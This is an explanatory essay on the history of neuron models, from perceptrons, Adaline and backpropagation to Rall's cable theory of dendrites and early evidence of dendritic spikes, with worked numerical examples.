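new θ = old θ − η(t − y)

Here t is the correct output, y is the actual output, and the other symbols have their usual meanings.

For example, a unit with two inputs might start with both weights at 1 and a threshold of 2, so it fires only when both inputs are active. The trainer wants it to fire whenever input 1 is active and to ignore input 2. The learning rate is 1.

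- **First update:** the trainer activates input 1 alone. The unit computes 1 − 2 = −1 and stays silent, but it should have fired, so t − y is 1. The weight of input 1 rises to 2 and the threshold falls to 1. The weight of input 2 stays at 1 because that input was inactive.
- **Second update:** the trainer activates input 2 alone. The unit computes 1 − 1 = 0 and fires, but it should have stayed silent, so t − y is −1. The weight of input 2 falls to 0 and the threshold rises to 2.

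The unit now gives the right output for all four combinations of inputs. Its connection from input 2 has a weight of zero, which has the same effect as having no connection.

Each weight changes according to the activity of its own input and an error signal shared by the whole unit. A synapse could plausibly have access to both, so comparing a weight to a synapse is fairly natural. Rosenblatt and his colleagues also proved that if some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every example, the rule reaches such a setting after a finite number of corrections, provided that the trainer keeps presenting all the examples.

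### A neuron with seventeen knobs

At Stanford, the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff described a machine with adjustable gains, or weights, in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960). They called it Adaline, short for "adaptive linear". The operator entered a pattern on a four-by-four array of switches, each of which supplied +1 or −1. The machine multiplied each input by a gain, added up the results and showed the total on a meter. The operator set each gain by turning a knob, called a potentiometer. A seventeenth gain multiplied a constant input of +1 and so set the threshold. Widrow and Hoff called the circuit a neuron because it resembled von Neumann's simplified version of a neuron.

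The operator trained the machine by hand. After entering a pattern, he or she read off the difference between the desired total and the actual one, and changed all 17 gains by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error. Suppose the meter read 26 and should have read 60. Dividing the error of 34 equally among the 17 gains gives 2, so the operator would add 2 to each gain whose input was +1 and subtract 2 from each gain whose input was −1. The total would then be exactly 60. Adjusting the gains for the next pattern would disturb this result somewhat, but the errors became small as training went on.

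In one experiment, Widrow and Hoff trained Adaline on six patterns representing the letters T, G and F. The target meter readings were +60 for T, 0 for G and −60 for F. They report that the machine could usually adapt after ten to twenty patterns, and that its total experience was stored in the weights.

Widrow, Kim and Park (2022), in *The Hebbian-LMS Algorithm*, write the rule in its modern form:

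new weights = old weights + 2μ × error × input

The constant μ controls the step size, and setting 2μ to 1/17 reproduces the 1960 procedure. The formula resembles the perceptron rule but defines the error differently. Rosenblatt's procedure compares the final output with the correct one, so it makes no change once the sum is on the correct side of the threshold. Widrow and Hoff's rule compares the sum before the threshold is applied with a target, so the error shrinks gradually as the weights improve. Later methods for training networks with many layers also rely on errors that change gradually.

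Sixteen of Adaline's adjustable gains belonged to connections from the switches, and the seventeenth set the threshold, so even then not every adjustable number corresponded to a synapse.

### What one unit cannot compute

No choice of weights allows a single threshold unit to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is active and 0 otherwise. (Some real dendrites may be able to compute it by themselves.) The unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

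1. With neither input active, it must be silent, so 0 < θ.
2. With input 1 alone, it must fire, so w₁ ≥ θ.
3. With input 2 alone, it must fire, so w₂ ≥ θ.
4. With both inputs active, it must be silent, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, and this contradicts condition 4.

A single unit can compute only linearly separable functions. With two inputs, this means a straight line can separate the cases in which the unit should fire from those in which it should not. Of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, 14 are linearly separable, compared with 104 of 256 for three inputs and 1,882 of 65,536 for four. Widrow and Hoff knew in 1960 that the fraction of linearly separable functions shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows, but they still considered these functions useful because a machine could search for the best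 one without trying them all.

Three threshold units can compute exclusive-or. One computes "or", another computes "and", and the output unit gives the "or" signal a weight of 1 and the "and" signal a weight of −1, with a threshold of 1.

| Active inputs | "Or" unit | "And" unit | Sum − θ at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
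| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt proved that a perceptron with enough association cells can represent any classification of black-and-white patterns. The proof uses one association cell for every possible pattern, which he called uneconomical and of little practical interest. He left it to the reader to show that a network without association cells cannot represent every classification.

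In 1958 Rosenblatt also acknowledged that perceptrons had trouble recognising relations between objects. A perceptron could learn to name an object's colour if the object was on the left and its shape if it was on the right, but instructions such as "Name the object left of the square" were generally too difficult.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT systematically studied the limits of perceptrons in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Their main results concern machines with a layer of association cells, whose connections are fixed, and a single trained unit that adds up the cells' signals. They asked how many points of the retina an association cell must receive signals from. People often remember the book for showing that a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, but that limit applies only to a single unit without association cells, and researchers already knew about it.

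Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity, which means determining whether the number of active points on the retina is odd or even, requires at least one association cell that receives input from every point. (With two points, parity is exclusive-or.) For a retina of 20 by 20 points, that cell needs 400 inputs. They also proved that deciding whether a figure is connected requires cells with more and more inputs as the retina grows. So a machine that only adds up evidence from small patches of an image cannot detect some properties of the whole image.

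These theorems do not show that networks with more layers have the same limits or cannot be trained. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", but they presented this as a judgment for others to test. *From McCulloch-Pitts to Backpropagation* blames their book for a collapse in funding. Minsky and Papert later replied that research had stalled because nobody had found a better learning rule than Rosenblatt's. Their reply has some merit, because his rule trained only the final layer of connections. His 1962 book includes a section on "back-propagating error correction procedures" for the earlier connections, but these did not lead to a generally successful method.

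### Adding power without changing the unit

Two developments in the 1980s revived interest in neural networks, and neither needed a more complicated neuron. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of threshold units in which every unit connects to every other. The network stores patterns in its weights and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged copy.

To store a pattern, the network raises the weight between two units by 1 if they have the same state in the pattern, and lowers it by 1 if they have different states. Suppose each state is either +1 or −1, and four units store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). The network then starts at (+1, −1, −1, −1), with the second unit wrong. That unit has a weight of +1 from the first unit and −1 from each of the other two, so its total input is (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3. Because the total is positive, the unit switches to +1,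 which restores the stored pattern.

When the network stores several patterns, each weight is the sum of contributions from all of them, so no single weight holds a particular memory. Rosenblatt had emphasised this in 1958, predicting that removing some association cells would slightly weaken all of a perceptron's memories instead of erasing a few. Hopfield found that a network of N units could store about 0.15N random patterns, or roughly 15 for 100 units, before recall became unreliable.

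Hopfield's weights are symmetric, so the weight from unit A to unit B equals the weight from B to A. A network of 100 units therefore has 9,900 connections but only 4,950 separate weights. Hopfield's proof that the network settles into a stable state depends on this symmetry. Real neurons that connect to each other do so through separate synapses, which need not be equally strong.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method for training networks with hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. Their paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed that hidden units could learn useful features of their input without a designer choosing them. *From McCulloch-Pitts to Backpropagation* credits Seppo Linnainmaa with the mathematics behind the method in 1970 and Paul Werbos with applying it to neural networks in 1974.

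Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error. The threshold unit is unsuitable for this, because a small change in a weight usually leaves its output exactly the same. Rumelhart and colleagues used the sigmoid instead, whose output changes smoothly. The network first computes its output in the normal way. The algorithm then works backward from the output and gives each unit an error signal, which measures how much the total error would change if that unit's weighted sum rose slightly. A hidden unit's signal is

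(sum over the units it feeds of weight × their error signal) × slope of its sigmoid

For example, suppose a hidden unit feeds one output unit through a weight of 3, the output unit's error signal is 0.1, and the slope of the hidden unit's sigmoid is 0.25. The hidden unit's error signal is then 3 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.075. With an input of 1 and a learning rate of 1, the weight on that input falls by 0.075. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives a correction for every weight in the network.

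In a small demonstration in the course notes, a network learns to classify 600 points that form two interlocking crescents, which no straight line can separate. The network has two inputs, hidden layers of 16 and 8 sigmoid units, and one output. It has 193 parameters, made up of 25 thresholds and one weight for each of its 168 connections. After 5,000 rounds of training on the 600 points, it classifies 99.3% of them correctly.

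In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as required. Like the equivalence theorems of 1943, this result shows that a suitable network exists, but not that it is small. It gave modellers a reason to keep the unit simple, because they could add units when they needed more complicated behaviour.

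### Crick's objection to the simple unit's biology

Researchers who use networks of this kind to explain thought and behaviour became known as connectionists. They favoured the simple unit partly because they could prove things about it. Rosenblatt wrote that his perceptron was "by no means" a complete model of the brain but was at least "an analyzable model". The convergence proof depends on a simple weighted sum, and such results would be much harder to prove for a neuron with many interacting branches. Backpropagation added a practical argument, since it can train any number of smooth units. The units also suit computers. Olshausen and Hillar describe a neural network as a series of matrix-vector multiplications and thresholding operations that run in parallel, and hardware that does these operations quickly can run very large networks.

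These are good reasons for an engineer to use simple units, but they are not evidence that real neurons are simple. The leading connectionists generally accepted this. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams ended their 1986 paper by saying that their procedure, in its current form, was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". They hoped it would encourage a search for more plausible methods. Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues also included a chapter on the anatomy of the cortex, by Francis Crick and Chiko Asanuma, in their collection *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986).

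Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA before turning to neuroscience, argued in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that backpropagation was very unlikely to occur in the brain. It would require error signals to travel rapidly backward along axons, from the synapses to the cell that sent the original signal, and nobody had observed this. (The action potentials that travel back into a neuron's own dendrites do not carry errors to the cells that supplied its input.) He also objected that a single artificial unit often excites some units and inhibits others, whereas cortical neurons generally do one or the other.

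Crick's broader complaint was about the models' purpose. An engineer succeeds by building a useful machine, but a neuroscientist wants to know how the brain works. A network that performs a task well may not perform it the way the brain does.

Some researchers responded by looking for learning rules that do not need backward signals in axons. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks* (1991), Pietro Mazzoni, Richard Andersen and Michael Jordan trained a network to locate an object relative to the head, given the object's position on the retina and the direction of the eyes. They used a single reward signal that reached every unit. The network's hidden units came to respond much like neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys, as had the hidden units of networks trained by backpropagation.

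Backpropagation sends each error back through the same weight that carried the original signal. A brain with separate return connections would need some way to keep the two sets of weights equal. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016), Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues instead sent the errors back through fixed random weights, and found that the forward weights adjusted so that these errors became useful. Their network recognised handwritten digits about as well as one trained by standard backpropagation.

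The replies weaken Crick's claim that a brain could not learn in a similar way, but they do not show that brains do learn this way. Some of them also replace the point neuron with a more detailed model. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2017), Jordan Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Blake Richards used model neurons that receive sensory input and feedback in separate compartments, so the feedback can guide learning without mixing with the sensory signal.

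*From McCulloch-Pitts to Backpropagation* rates the biological basis of the 1943 neuron as high, the perceptron's as moderate and the backpropagation network's as low. The first rating seems generous for a model without dendrites. The unit changed little between 1943 and 1986, and the models became less biologically plausible mainly because of how they were trained.

### Where weights and connections come apart

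Each connection in the crescent network has its own weight, so an analyst can compare weights with synapses one to one. This isn't possible in many modern networks, because many connections share one weight.

In convolutional networks, which Yann LeCun and colleagues applied to handwritten digits in 1989, many connections share the same weight. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in an image, for instance to detect vertical edges. Suppose a network applies a 3-by-3 filter to a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels, with a blank border so that the filter can be centred on every pixel. The filter has 50,176 positions, and the unit at each position has 9 inputs. The layer therefore has 451,584 connections but only 9 weights, or 10 parameters if the filter has an adjustable threshold.

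During training, the algorithm adds up the corrections from all 50,176 positions and applies the total to the shared weight, so what the filter learns in one corner of the image applies everywhere else. A brain with edge detectors all over its visual field would need separate synapses for each of them, and known synapses cannot copy their strengths to thousands of others. An analyst would count 9 synapses for this layer if each parameter stood for one, or 451,584 if each connection did.

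Transformers, the networks behind large language models, also reuse their weights. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and applies the same weights to every token. A layer with a million weights performs a billion multiplications on a text of 1,000 tokens. The layer would have a billion connections if it were drawn with separate units for each token.

When a transformer produces text one token at a time, its reuse of weights is closer to biology than a convolution's. It applies the same weight to one token after another, much as a synapse transmits many signals in succession with roughly the same strength. But a transformer can also process all the tokens of a prompt at once, and each weight then takes the place of many connections.

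Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, departs further from the idea of a stored connection. For each token, the network computes two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. It compares one token's query with the key of each token it can draw on, which gives a score for each. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, producing positive fractions that add up to 1. These fractions determine how much information the first token takes from each. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the fractions are about 0.88 and 0.12. If a different word in the text changes the scores to 0 and 2, the fractions swap.

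The network uses these fractions as weights, multiplying signals by them and adding up the results, but they are not parameters. Training adjusts the numbers that the network uses to compute queries and keys, while the fractions depend on the text. With 1,000 tokens that can all draw on one another, a single attention operation computes a million fractions, none of which are stored in the trained model.

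## The case that a neuron's shape matters even if its dendrites are passive

In the 1950s, while engineers were learning to train networks of point neurons, the usual view among physiologists was that synapses far out on the dendrites had almost no effect on whether a cell fired. Wilfrid Rall, an American biophysicist, thought this view came from a mistake about how current flows through a branching cell. Segev, Rinzel and Shepherd (1995), who collected his main papers with commentaries by his colleagues in *The Theoretical Foundation of Dendritic Function*, credit him with challenging the assumption that a neuron has the same voltage throughout, which theoretical models had made since McCulloch and Pitts.

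In most of Rall's early calculations, the dendrites are passive and generate no spikes of their own, yet the position of a synapse still affects what reaches the soma.

### A soma that behaves like a point

Rall trained as a physicist and worked on the Manhattan Project. He then studied biophysics at the University of Chicago, where he sat in on Rashevsky's course. In 1949 he moved to Dunedin, New Zealand, to work with the physiologist John Eccles. Soon afterwards Eccles and his colleagues began recording from inside cats' motor neurons, the cells in the spinal cord whose axons make muscles contract.

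One of Rall's first results supported the point-neuron model. Rafael Lorente de Nó had claimed in 1938 that synapses on the soma add up only if they are close together. In 1953 Rall calculated how quickly a local change in voltage spreads over a spherical soma. Because the inside of the soma is wide and conducts well, differences in voltage across it disappear within microseconds, about a thousand times faster than the membrane loses its charge. Synapses on the soma therefore add up equally well however far apart they are.

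Most of a neuron's synapses are on its dendrites, which are much thinner than the soma. If every synapse were on the soma, as McCulloch and Pitts's description implied, a single voltage would describe the cell's response to its inputs very well.

### A time constant that came out too short

In the mid-1950s, groups in Australia, Japan and the United States passed a steady current into the soma of a motor neuron and recorded how quickly the voltage settled. They assumed the voltage would rise as it does in an integrate-and-fire neuron, reaching 63% of its final value after one time constant. Some of the time constants they calculated were less than half the value of about 4 milliseconds that physiologists had earlier inferred from how quickly synaptic potentials fade.

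If the membrane lost its charge so quickly, something had to be sustaining the synaptic potentials. Eccles and his colleagues suggested that the neurotransmitter kept acting, so a residual current flowed into the cell for as long as each potential lasted.

Rall offered a simpler explanation in a short note in *Science* in 1957. Some of the injected current flows into the dendrites, so the voltage at the soma does not follow the expected curve. He compared two extreme cases:

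Soma without dendrites: V/Vₛ = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

Dendrites without soma: V/Vₛ = erf(√(t/τ))

Here V is the change in voltage at time t, Vₛ is its final value, τ is the membrane time constant, and erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. With dendrites alone, the voltage reaches half its final value in a third of the time a soma alone takes, and it reaches 63% after 0.41τ instead of τ. An experimenter who assumed the curve for a soma alone would therefore estimate a time constant of 1.6 milliseconds when the true value was 4.

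Because real cells have both a soma and dendrites, Rall also calculated a case in which the dendrites draw five times as much current as the soma. He concluded that the experimenters had underestimated the time constant by a factor of about two. His correction made the measurements agree with the fading of synaptic potentials, so a residual current was no longer needed to explain the discrepancy.

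Eccles did not accept this. In 1959 he and his colleagues conceded that some current enters the dendrites, but argued that the effect was small and that the residual current was real. In their commentary on the dispute, Julian Jack and Stephen Redman point out that this reply was inconsistent, because Eccles's group calculated the current with a single-voltage model and then explained an odd feature of the result by current spreading into distant dendrites.

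Rall responded in 1960 with a better way to measure the time constant. For dendrites alone, multiplying the slope of the voltage curve by √t gives a quantity proportional to e^(−t/τ). The logarithm of this quantity, plotted against time, is a straight line with slope −1/τ. The method also works for a cell with a soma, as long as the dendrites draw most of the current. Rall applied it to two cells from the 1959 recordings and found that the published time constants were about 30% too low.

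### The cable equation and the length constant

Rall adapted a theory that physiologists already used for axons. Besides the leaking and charging currents of the integrate-and-fire model, it includes a current along the dendrite's core. Balancing the three in a short stretch of dendrite gives the cable equation:

λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V

V is now the difference between the membrane potential and its resting value at distance x along the dendrite and time t. The left side represents the net current arriving from neighbouring stretches of dendrite. The terms on the right represent the current that charges the membrane and the current that leaks through it. If the voltage is the same everywhere, the left side is zero and the cable equation reduces to τ dV/dt = −V, which is the leaky equation of the integrate-and-fire neuron with no input.

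The time constant τ equals RₘCₘ, where Rₘ is the resistance of one square centimetre of membrane, in Ω·cm², and Cₘ is the capacitance of the same area. The length constant λ is

λ = √((d/4)(Rₘ/Rᵢ))

where d is the dendrite's diameter and Rᵢ is the resistivity of the fluid inside it, in Ω·cm. A leakier membrane has a lower Rₘ and so a shorter λ. Signals travel further in thick dendrites, because doubling the diameter doubles the leak but cuts the resistance of the core to a quarter.

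On a long, unbranched cable, a steady voltage V₀ at one point falls to V₀e^(−x/λ) at a distance x, so 37% of it remains after one length constant (λ). For example, if a dendrite is 2 µm (0.0002 cm) thick, with an Rᵢ of 150 Ω·cm and an Rₘ of 20,000 Ω·cm², λ is √(0.00005 × 133.3) = 0.0816 cm, or about 816 µm, and 61% of the voltage remains after 400 µm. If Rₘ is 1,000 Ω·cm², λ is about 183 µm and 11% remains after the same distance.

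The dispute about dendrites was therefore largely about Rₘ. The table shows results for the same 2 µm dendrite using the values that physiologists proposed.

| Rₘ (Ω·cm²) | Status | λ | Steady signal left after 400 µm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Estimate by Eccles's group, 1955 | 129 µm | 5% |
| 1,000 | Low end of Rall's range, 1959 | 183 µm | 11% |
| 4,000 | Near the middle of Rall's range, 1959 | 365 µm | 33% |
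| 20,000 | Within the range accepted by 1995 | 816 µm | 61% |

### Why the estimates differed so much

Physiologists could not measure Rₘ directly, so they measured the resistance of the whole cell, which averaged about 1.2 million ohms in cat motor neurons, and calculated Rₘ from the cell's dimensions. A larger cell has more membrane for current to leak through, so the same total resistance implies that each square centimetre leaks less. Anyone who underestimates the size of the dendrites will therefore underestimate Rₘ.

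Eccles's "standard motoneurone" had a soma 70 µm across and six dendrites, each 5 µm thick. For his 1959 paper, Rall measured real cells in published photographs and drawings. Some were human neurons isolated from fresh autopsy tissue. These had 7 to 12 main dendrites, and in adults most were 4 to 15 µm thick. Rall concluded that the membrane resistance Rₘ was between 1,000 and 8,000 Ω·cm², probably around 4,000 to 5,000. With a typical membrane capacitance of 1 µF/cm², 4,000 Ω·cm² gives a time constant of 4 milliseconds, the value he had defended in 1957.

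He also estimated that the dendrites draw 21 to 35 times as much steady current as the soma, whereas Eccles's group used a ratio of 2.3. Rall's estimate means that at least 95% of a current injected into a motor neuron's soma leaves through the dendrites, compared with 70% under the Eccles group's ratio.

These differences led to opposite views of distant synapses. Eccles calculated that the dendrites were more than three length constants long. On a long cable, a steady signal travelling that distance would shrink to less than 5% of its original size. Rall estimated their length at one to two length constants, which would leave 14% to 37%.

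In his autobiographical essay *Wilfrid Rall*, Rall recalls that the *Journal of General Physiology* rejected his full theory in 1958 after a hostile review. He identified Eccles as the reviewer from notes in the margins. *Experimental Neurology*, a new and little-known journal, published the work instead. As late as 1964, Eccles wrote that synapses on the more remote parts of dendrites were "virtually ineffective".

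Most accounts of this dispute come from Rall and his friends, but later measurements also favour him. Segev and colleagues give a range of 5,000 to 50,000 Ω·cm² for Rₘ, depending on the type of neuron and experimental conditions. Even Rall's estimate was at or below the bottom of this range. *Factors mediating powerful voltage attenuation along CA1 pyramidal neuron dendrites* (Golding, Mickus and colleagues, 2005) reports time constants of about 43 milliseconds for hippocampal neurons, roughly ten times the value in dispute in 1957. These measurements used caesium chloride, which blocks some of the membrane's channels.

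Experiments on single synaptic connections gave more direct support. Rall had calculated that a potential from a distant synapse should rise later at the soma and last longer than one from a nearby synapse. At the US National Institutes of Health, Robert Burke stimulated single nerve fibres and recorded the small potentials they produced in motor neurons. Rall, Burke and their colleagues compared the shapes of these potentials with the theory in 1967, and Rall believes that their joint paper persuaded most neurophysiologists. In 1983 Redman and Bruce Walmsley stained both the incoming fibre and the motor neuron to see where the synapses were. The positions agreed very well with those they had inferred from the potentials.

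### One cylinder for a whole tree

The formula for a long cable does not apply directly to a branching tree. Rall's 1959 paper gives a method that works for a tree of any shape, starting at the tips and moving inward one branch at a time. Rall also found a condition under which the whole tree behaves like a single unbranched cylinder.

The condition depends on how easily current can enter a dendrite. For a long cylinder, this input conductance is

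G = (π/2) d^(3/2) / √(RₘRᵢ)

The conductance is proportional to the diameter raised to the power 3/2. Suppose a parent dendrite of diameter d splits into two branches of diameters d₁ and d₂. If

d₁^(3/2) + d₂^(3/2) = d^(3/2)

the two branches together draw exactly as much current as a continuation of the parent would. A 4 µm dendrite meets this condition if it splits into two branches of about 2.52 µm, since 4^(3/2) is 8 and 2.52^(3/2) is about 4.

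If every branch point obeys this 3/2 power rule, the membrane is uniform, and all the tips are the same number of length constants from the soma, then the tree is equivalent to one cylinder with the diameter of its trunk. The tree doesn't have to be symmetrical. Real dendrites fit the rule only roughly. In one cat motor neuron that Rall examined, a 6.5 µm dendrite split into branches of 5 and 4 µm, whose diameters, each raised to the 3/2 power, added up to 16% more than the rule requires.

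The equivalent cylinder replaces hundreds of branches with a single line, but position along the line still matters. It also treats an input as if it were spread across every branch at that distance from the soma. In the 1970s, Rall and John Rinzel analyzed an input to only one branch and found that it produces a large voltage in that branch and a much smaller one at the soma. According to Segev and colleagues, a steady voltage may shrink about tenfold between a distant tip and the soma, and a brief one a hundredfold or more.

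Brief signals lose less than these figures suggest, because they also spread out in time. If V starts and ends at zero, integrating the cable equation over time removes the ∂V/∂t term, so the area under the voltage curve shrinks only as much as a steady voltage would. A distant synapse produces a low, prolonged potential at the soma, which can still help to fire the cell if other inputs arrive while it lasts.

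### The order in which synapses are active

In 1964 Rall used a computer to study the effect of inputs arriving at different places and times on a neuron. He divided the equivalent cylinder into ten compartments, each with its own voltage, and let current flow between neighbours. Compartment 1 was the soma and compartment 10 was the far end of the dendrites.

Rall placed excitatory synapses at four locations: A in compartments 2 and 3, nearest the soma, B in 4 and 5, C in 6 and 7, and D in 8 and 9. He activated them one after another, each for a quarter of the membrane time constant. When he worked outward from A to D, the voltage at the soma peaked at about the same level as with A alone and then stayed on a plateau. When he worked inward from D to A, the peak was nearly twice as high.

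The difference comes from the time signals take to travel. When the distant synapses go first, their slow potentials reach the soma at about the same time as the later signals from nearby synapses, so they add up. When the nearby synapses go first, their effect has begun to fade before the distant signals arrive. If the cell's threshold lies between the peak voltages that these two orders produce at the soma, the cell fires only when activity moves towards the soma. Rall suggested that a neuron could use this to detect movement.

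Rall's 1964 chapter cites McCulloch and Pitts's paper, according to the reference list in ModelDB's *Effects of synaptic location and timing on synaptic integration (Rall 1964)*. Their memoryless unit cannot by itself distinguish a sequence of inputs from its reverse. Nor can an integrate-and-fire neuron whose four inputs have equal weights, since reversing the order of identical inputs changes nothing.

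Giving the distant inputs smaller weights helps only a little. Suppose A, B, C and D raise the voltage of an integrate-and-fire neuron by 4, 3, 2 and 1 units, and arrive a quarter of a time constant apart. The voltage peaks at about 6.8 in the order A, B, C, D and about 8.0 in the reverse order. This 19% difference is far smaller than the one in Rall's model. To come closer, the modeller would have to give each input its own delay and time course as well as its own weight. The model would still be a point neuron, because its inputs would add up in one place, so Rall's result is stronger evidence against the usual point neuron than against point neurons in general.

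### When distance is only a change of weight

Rall's theory also gives the point neuron its best defence. The cable equation is linear, so if each synapse injects a fixed current, the voltage at the soma is the sum of the voltages that the synapses would produce separately. Suppose a fraction kᵢ of the signal from synapse i reaches the soma. The total is then

k₁w₁x₁ + k₂w₂x₂ + … + kₙwₙxₙ

A modeller can multiply each k by its w and call the product the weight. If Rₘ is 20,000 Ω·cm², a synapse with a weight of 5 that sits 400 µm along the 2 µm dendrite acts like a synapse on the soma with a weight of about 3.1. A training procedure that adjusts the weights doesn't need the distance as an input. Some neurons also appear to strengthen their distant synapses, which would leave the modeller even less to correct.

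A single voltage is also a fair approximation for some cells. Current cannot flow past the tip of a real dendrite, so in an equivalent cylinder L length constants long, a steady voltage at the soma falls only to 1/cosh(L) of its value by the tip. Here cosh(L) is the average of e^L and e^(−L). Segev and colleagues report values of L from about 0.3 to 2. The voltage at the tip is 96% of the soma's in the shortest of these cylinders, but only 27% in the longest.

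The argument about weights works when the inputs are small, slow and sparse. The inputs have to be small because a real synapse opens channels instead of injecting a fixed current. As the local voltage rises towards the level at which current through the channels would stop, each channel passes less current. If that level is E above rest, the synapse has a conductance g, and the rest of the cell has a conductance G as seen from that spot, the steady local voltage is

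V = E × g / (g + G)

The formula fails first on the thin branches that a point neuron omits, which have a resistance of a few hundred million ohms. At 300 million ohms, G is 3.3 nanosiemens (nS; 1 nS corresponds to a resistance of a billion ohms). If E is 65 mV, one synapse of 1 nS raises the local voltage by 15 mV. Two at the same spot raise it by 24 mV, not the 30 mV expected from adding their separate effects. On the soma of a motor neuron with a resistance of 1.2 million ohms, each would contribute only about 0.08 mV, and their effects would add almost exactly.

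Sparse inputs avoid much of this loss. In another of his 1964 models, Rall gave the tree separate branches and found that excitatory inputs on different branches far from the soma added up linearly there, while inputs at the same location did not. A weight that is correct for a synapse acting alone can therefore be too high when neighbouring synapses are active.

The inputs also have to be slow compared with the delays in the dendrites. If a group of synapses stays active for many time constants, the order in which they started hardly matters, and one weight per synapse may be enough. For brief inputs in quick succession, the order can matter as much as it did in Rall's sequences.

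Inhibition causes a more serious problem for the point-neuron model. Rall found that inhibition at the soma or at the same place as the excitation lowered the peak voltage at the soma, whereas inhibition further out on the dendrites did not. Because dendritic inhibition acts mostly within its own branch, a passive tree can come close to the idealised two-branch cell, and so behave differently from a point neuron even without dendritic spikes.

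The fractions kᵢ, and therefore the correct weight for each synapse, also depend on how busy the rest of the network is, because active synapses all over the cell make its membrane leakier. If background activity lowers the effective Rₘ of the 2 µm dendrite from 20,000 to 5,000 Ω·cm², λ halves to 408 µm and the share of a steady signal that survives 400 µm falls from 61% to 38%.

A point neuron can thus be a good model of a passive cell that receives many weak, scattered inputs and whose firing rate changes slowly, but it is a poor model of a cell that receives strong inputs close together, or for which timing and the placement of inhibition matter. Rall's calculations can show what a passive tree can do, but not how often a brain relies on it. According to Segev and colleagues, most neural network models still assumed a single voltage per neuron in 1995.

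Segev and colleagues note that Rall expected dendrites with voltage-dependent channels to be capable of richer computation, and that he is commonly misread as claiming that all dendrites are passive. But his theory gave sceptics a way to explain apparent signs of such channels without assuming the channels were there. Rodolfo Llinás had inferred from delays in electrical recordings that some dendrites in the cerebellum were active. *The 40-year history of modeling active dendrites in cerebellar Purkinje cells* (Bower, 2015) describes how William Calvin and David Hellerstein used Rall's theory in the 1960s to argue that current spreading through a passive cable could produce the same delays.

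## Early evidence of electrical spikes in dendrites, 1950s to 1980s

Others claimed that dendrites could be active before Llinás did. Experimenters reported signs of dendritic spikes from 1955 onwards, and by 1980 they had recorded such spikes from inside the dendrites of alligators, pigeons and guinea pigs. The usual view for decades, which Hu and colleagues describe as the traditional one, was that dendrites were passive cables.

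They used two kinds of electrode. An extracellular electrode sits in the fluid between cells and records field potentials, the small voltages that arise as currents flow into and out of many cells at once. A sharp electrode is a glass tube with a very fine tip, filled with salt solution. The experimenter pushes it through the membrane of a single cell to measure the voltage inside and inject current. In the early studies the tip usually ended up in the soma, because dendrites are much harder to hit.

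### Indirect signs, 1955 to 1961

A spike in a dendrite may have started near the soma and spread outward, or it may have started in the dendrite itself. Spikes that start in the dendrite are the greater problem for the point-neuron model because they transform a neuron's inputs before those inputs reach the soma.

*Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* (Manita, Miyakawa and colleagues, 2017) groups Paul Fatt's 1957 work with the evidence that spikes spread outward into the dendrites. *Diversity of Axonal and Dendritic Contributions to Neuronal Output* (Goaillard, Moubarak and colleagues, 2020) cites it among the early intracellular studies in which the soma and dendrites contributed to the shape of the action potential. Neither description implies that Fatt saw a spike begin in a dendrite.

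Evidence that spikes could start in the dendrites came mainly from pyramidal cells in the hippocampus. Their dendrites run side by side, so the currents of many cells add up to large field potentials. Cragg and Hamlyn (1955) reported evidence of dendritic spikes in *Action potentials of the pyramidal neurones in the hippocampus of the rabbit*, as did Per Andersen in 1960. According to Turner, Meyers and colleagues (1991), in *The site for initiation of action potential discharge over the somatodendritic axis*, these early studies found that when synapses excited the cells, spikes arose both where the axon leaves the soma and at one or more places in the dendrites.

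*Dendritic sodium spikes endow neurons with inverse firing rate response to correlated synaptic activity* describes both studies as field recordings that intracellular work later supported. Manita and colleagues list them as intracellular, apparently by mistake.

Some researchers thought dendrites were excitable but did not produce all-or-none spikes. Clare and Bishop (1955), in *Properties of dendrites; apical dendrites of the cat cortex*, described a response that weakens as it travels and has no refractory period, the interval after a spike in which a cell cannot fire again. They considered this the more general form of excitability and the axon's spike a special case.

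Eccles thought that remote dendrites had almost no effect, but he contributed to the evidence for active dendrites. *The behaviour of chromatolysed motoneurones studied by intracellular recording* (Eccles, Libet and Young, 1958) reports recordings from motor neurons undergoing chromatolysis, a reaction of the cell body to axon damage. Llinás later counted these cells among the clear cases of neurons with active dendrites. He and Motoy Kuno studied them further in *Enhancement of synaptic transmission by dendritic potentials in chromatolysed motoneurones of the cat* (Kuno and Llinás, 1970). Because these cells were injured, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that healthy motor neurons behave the same way.

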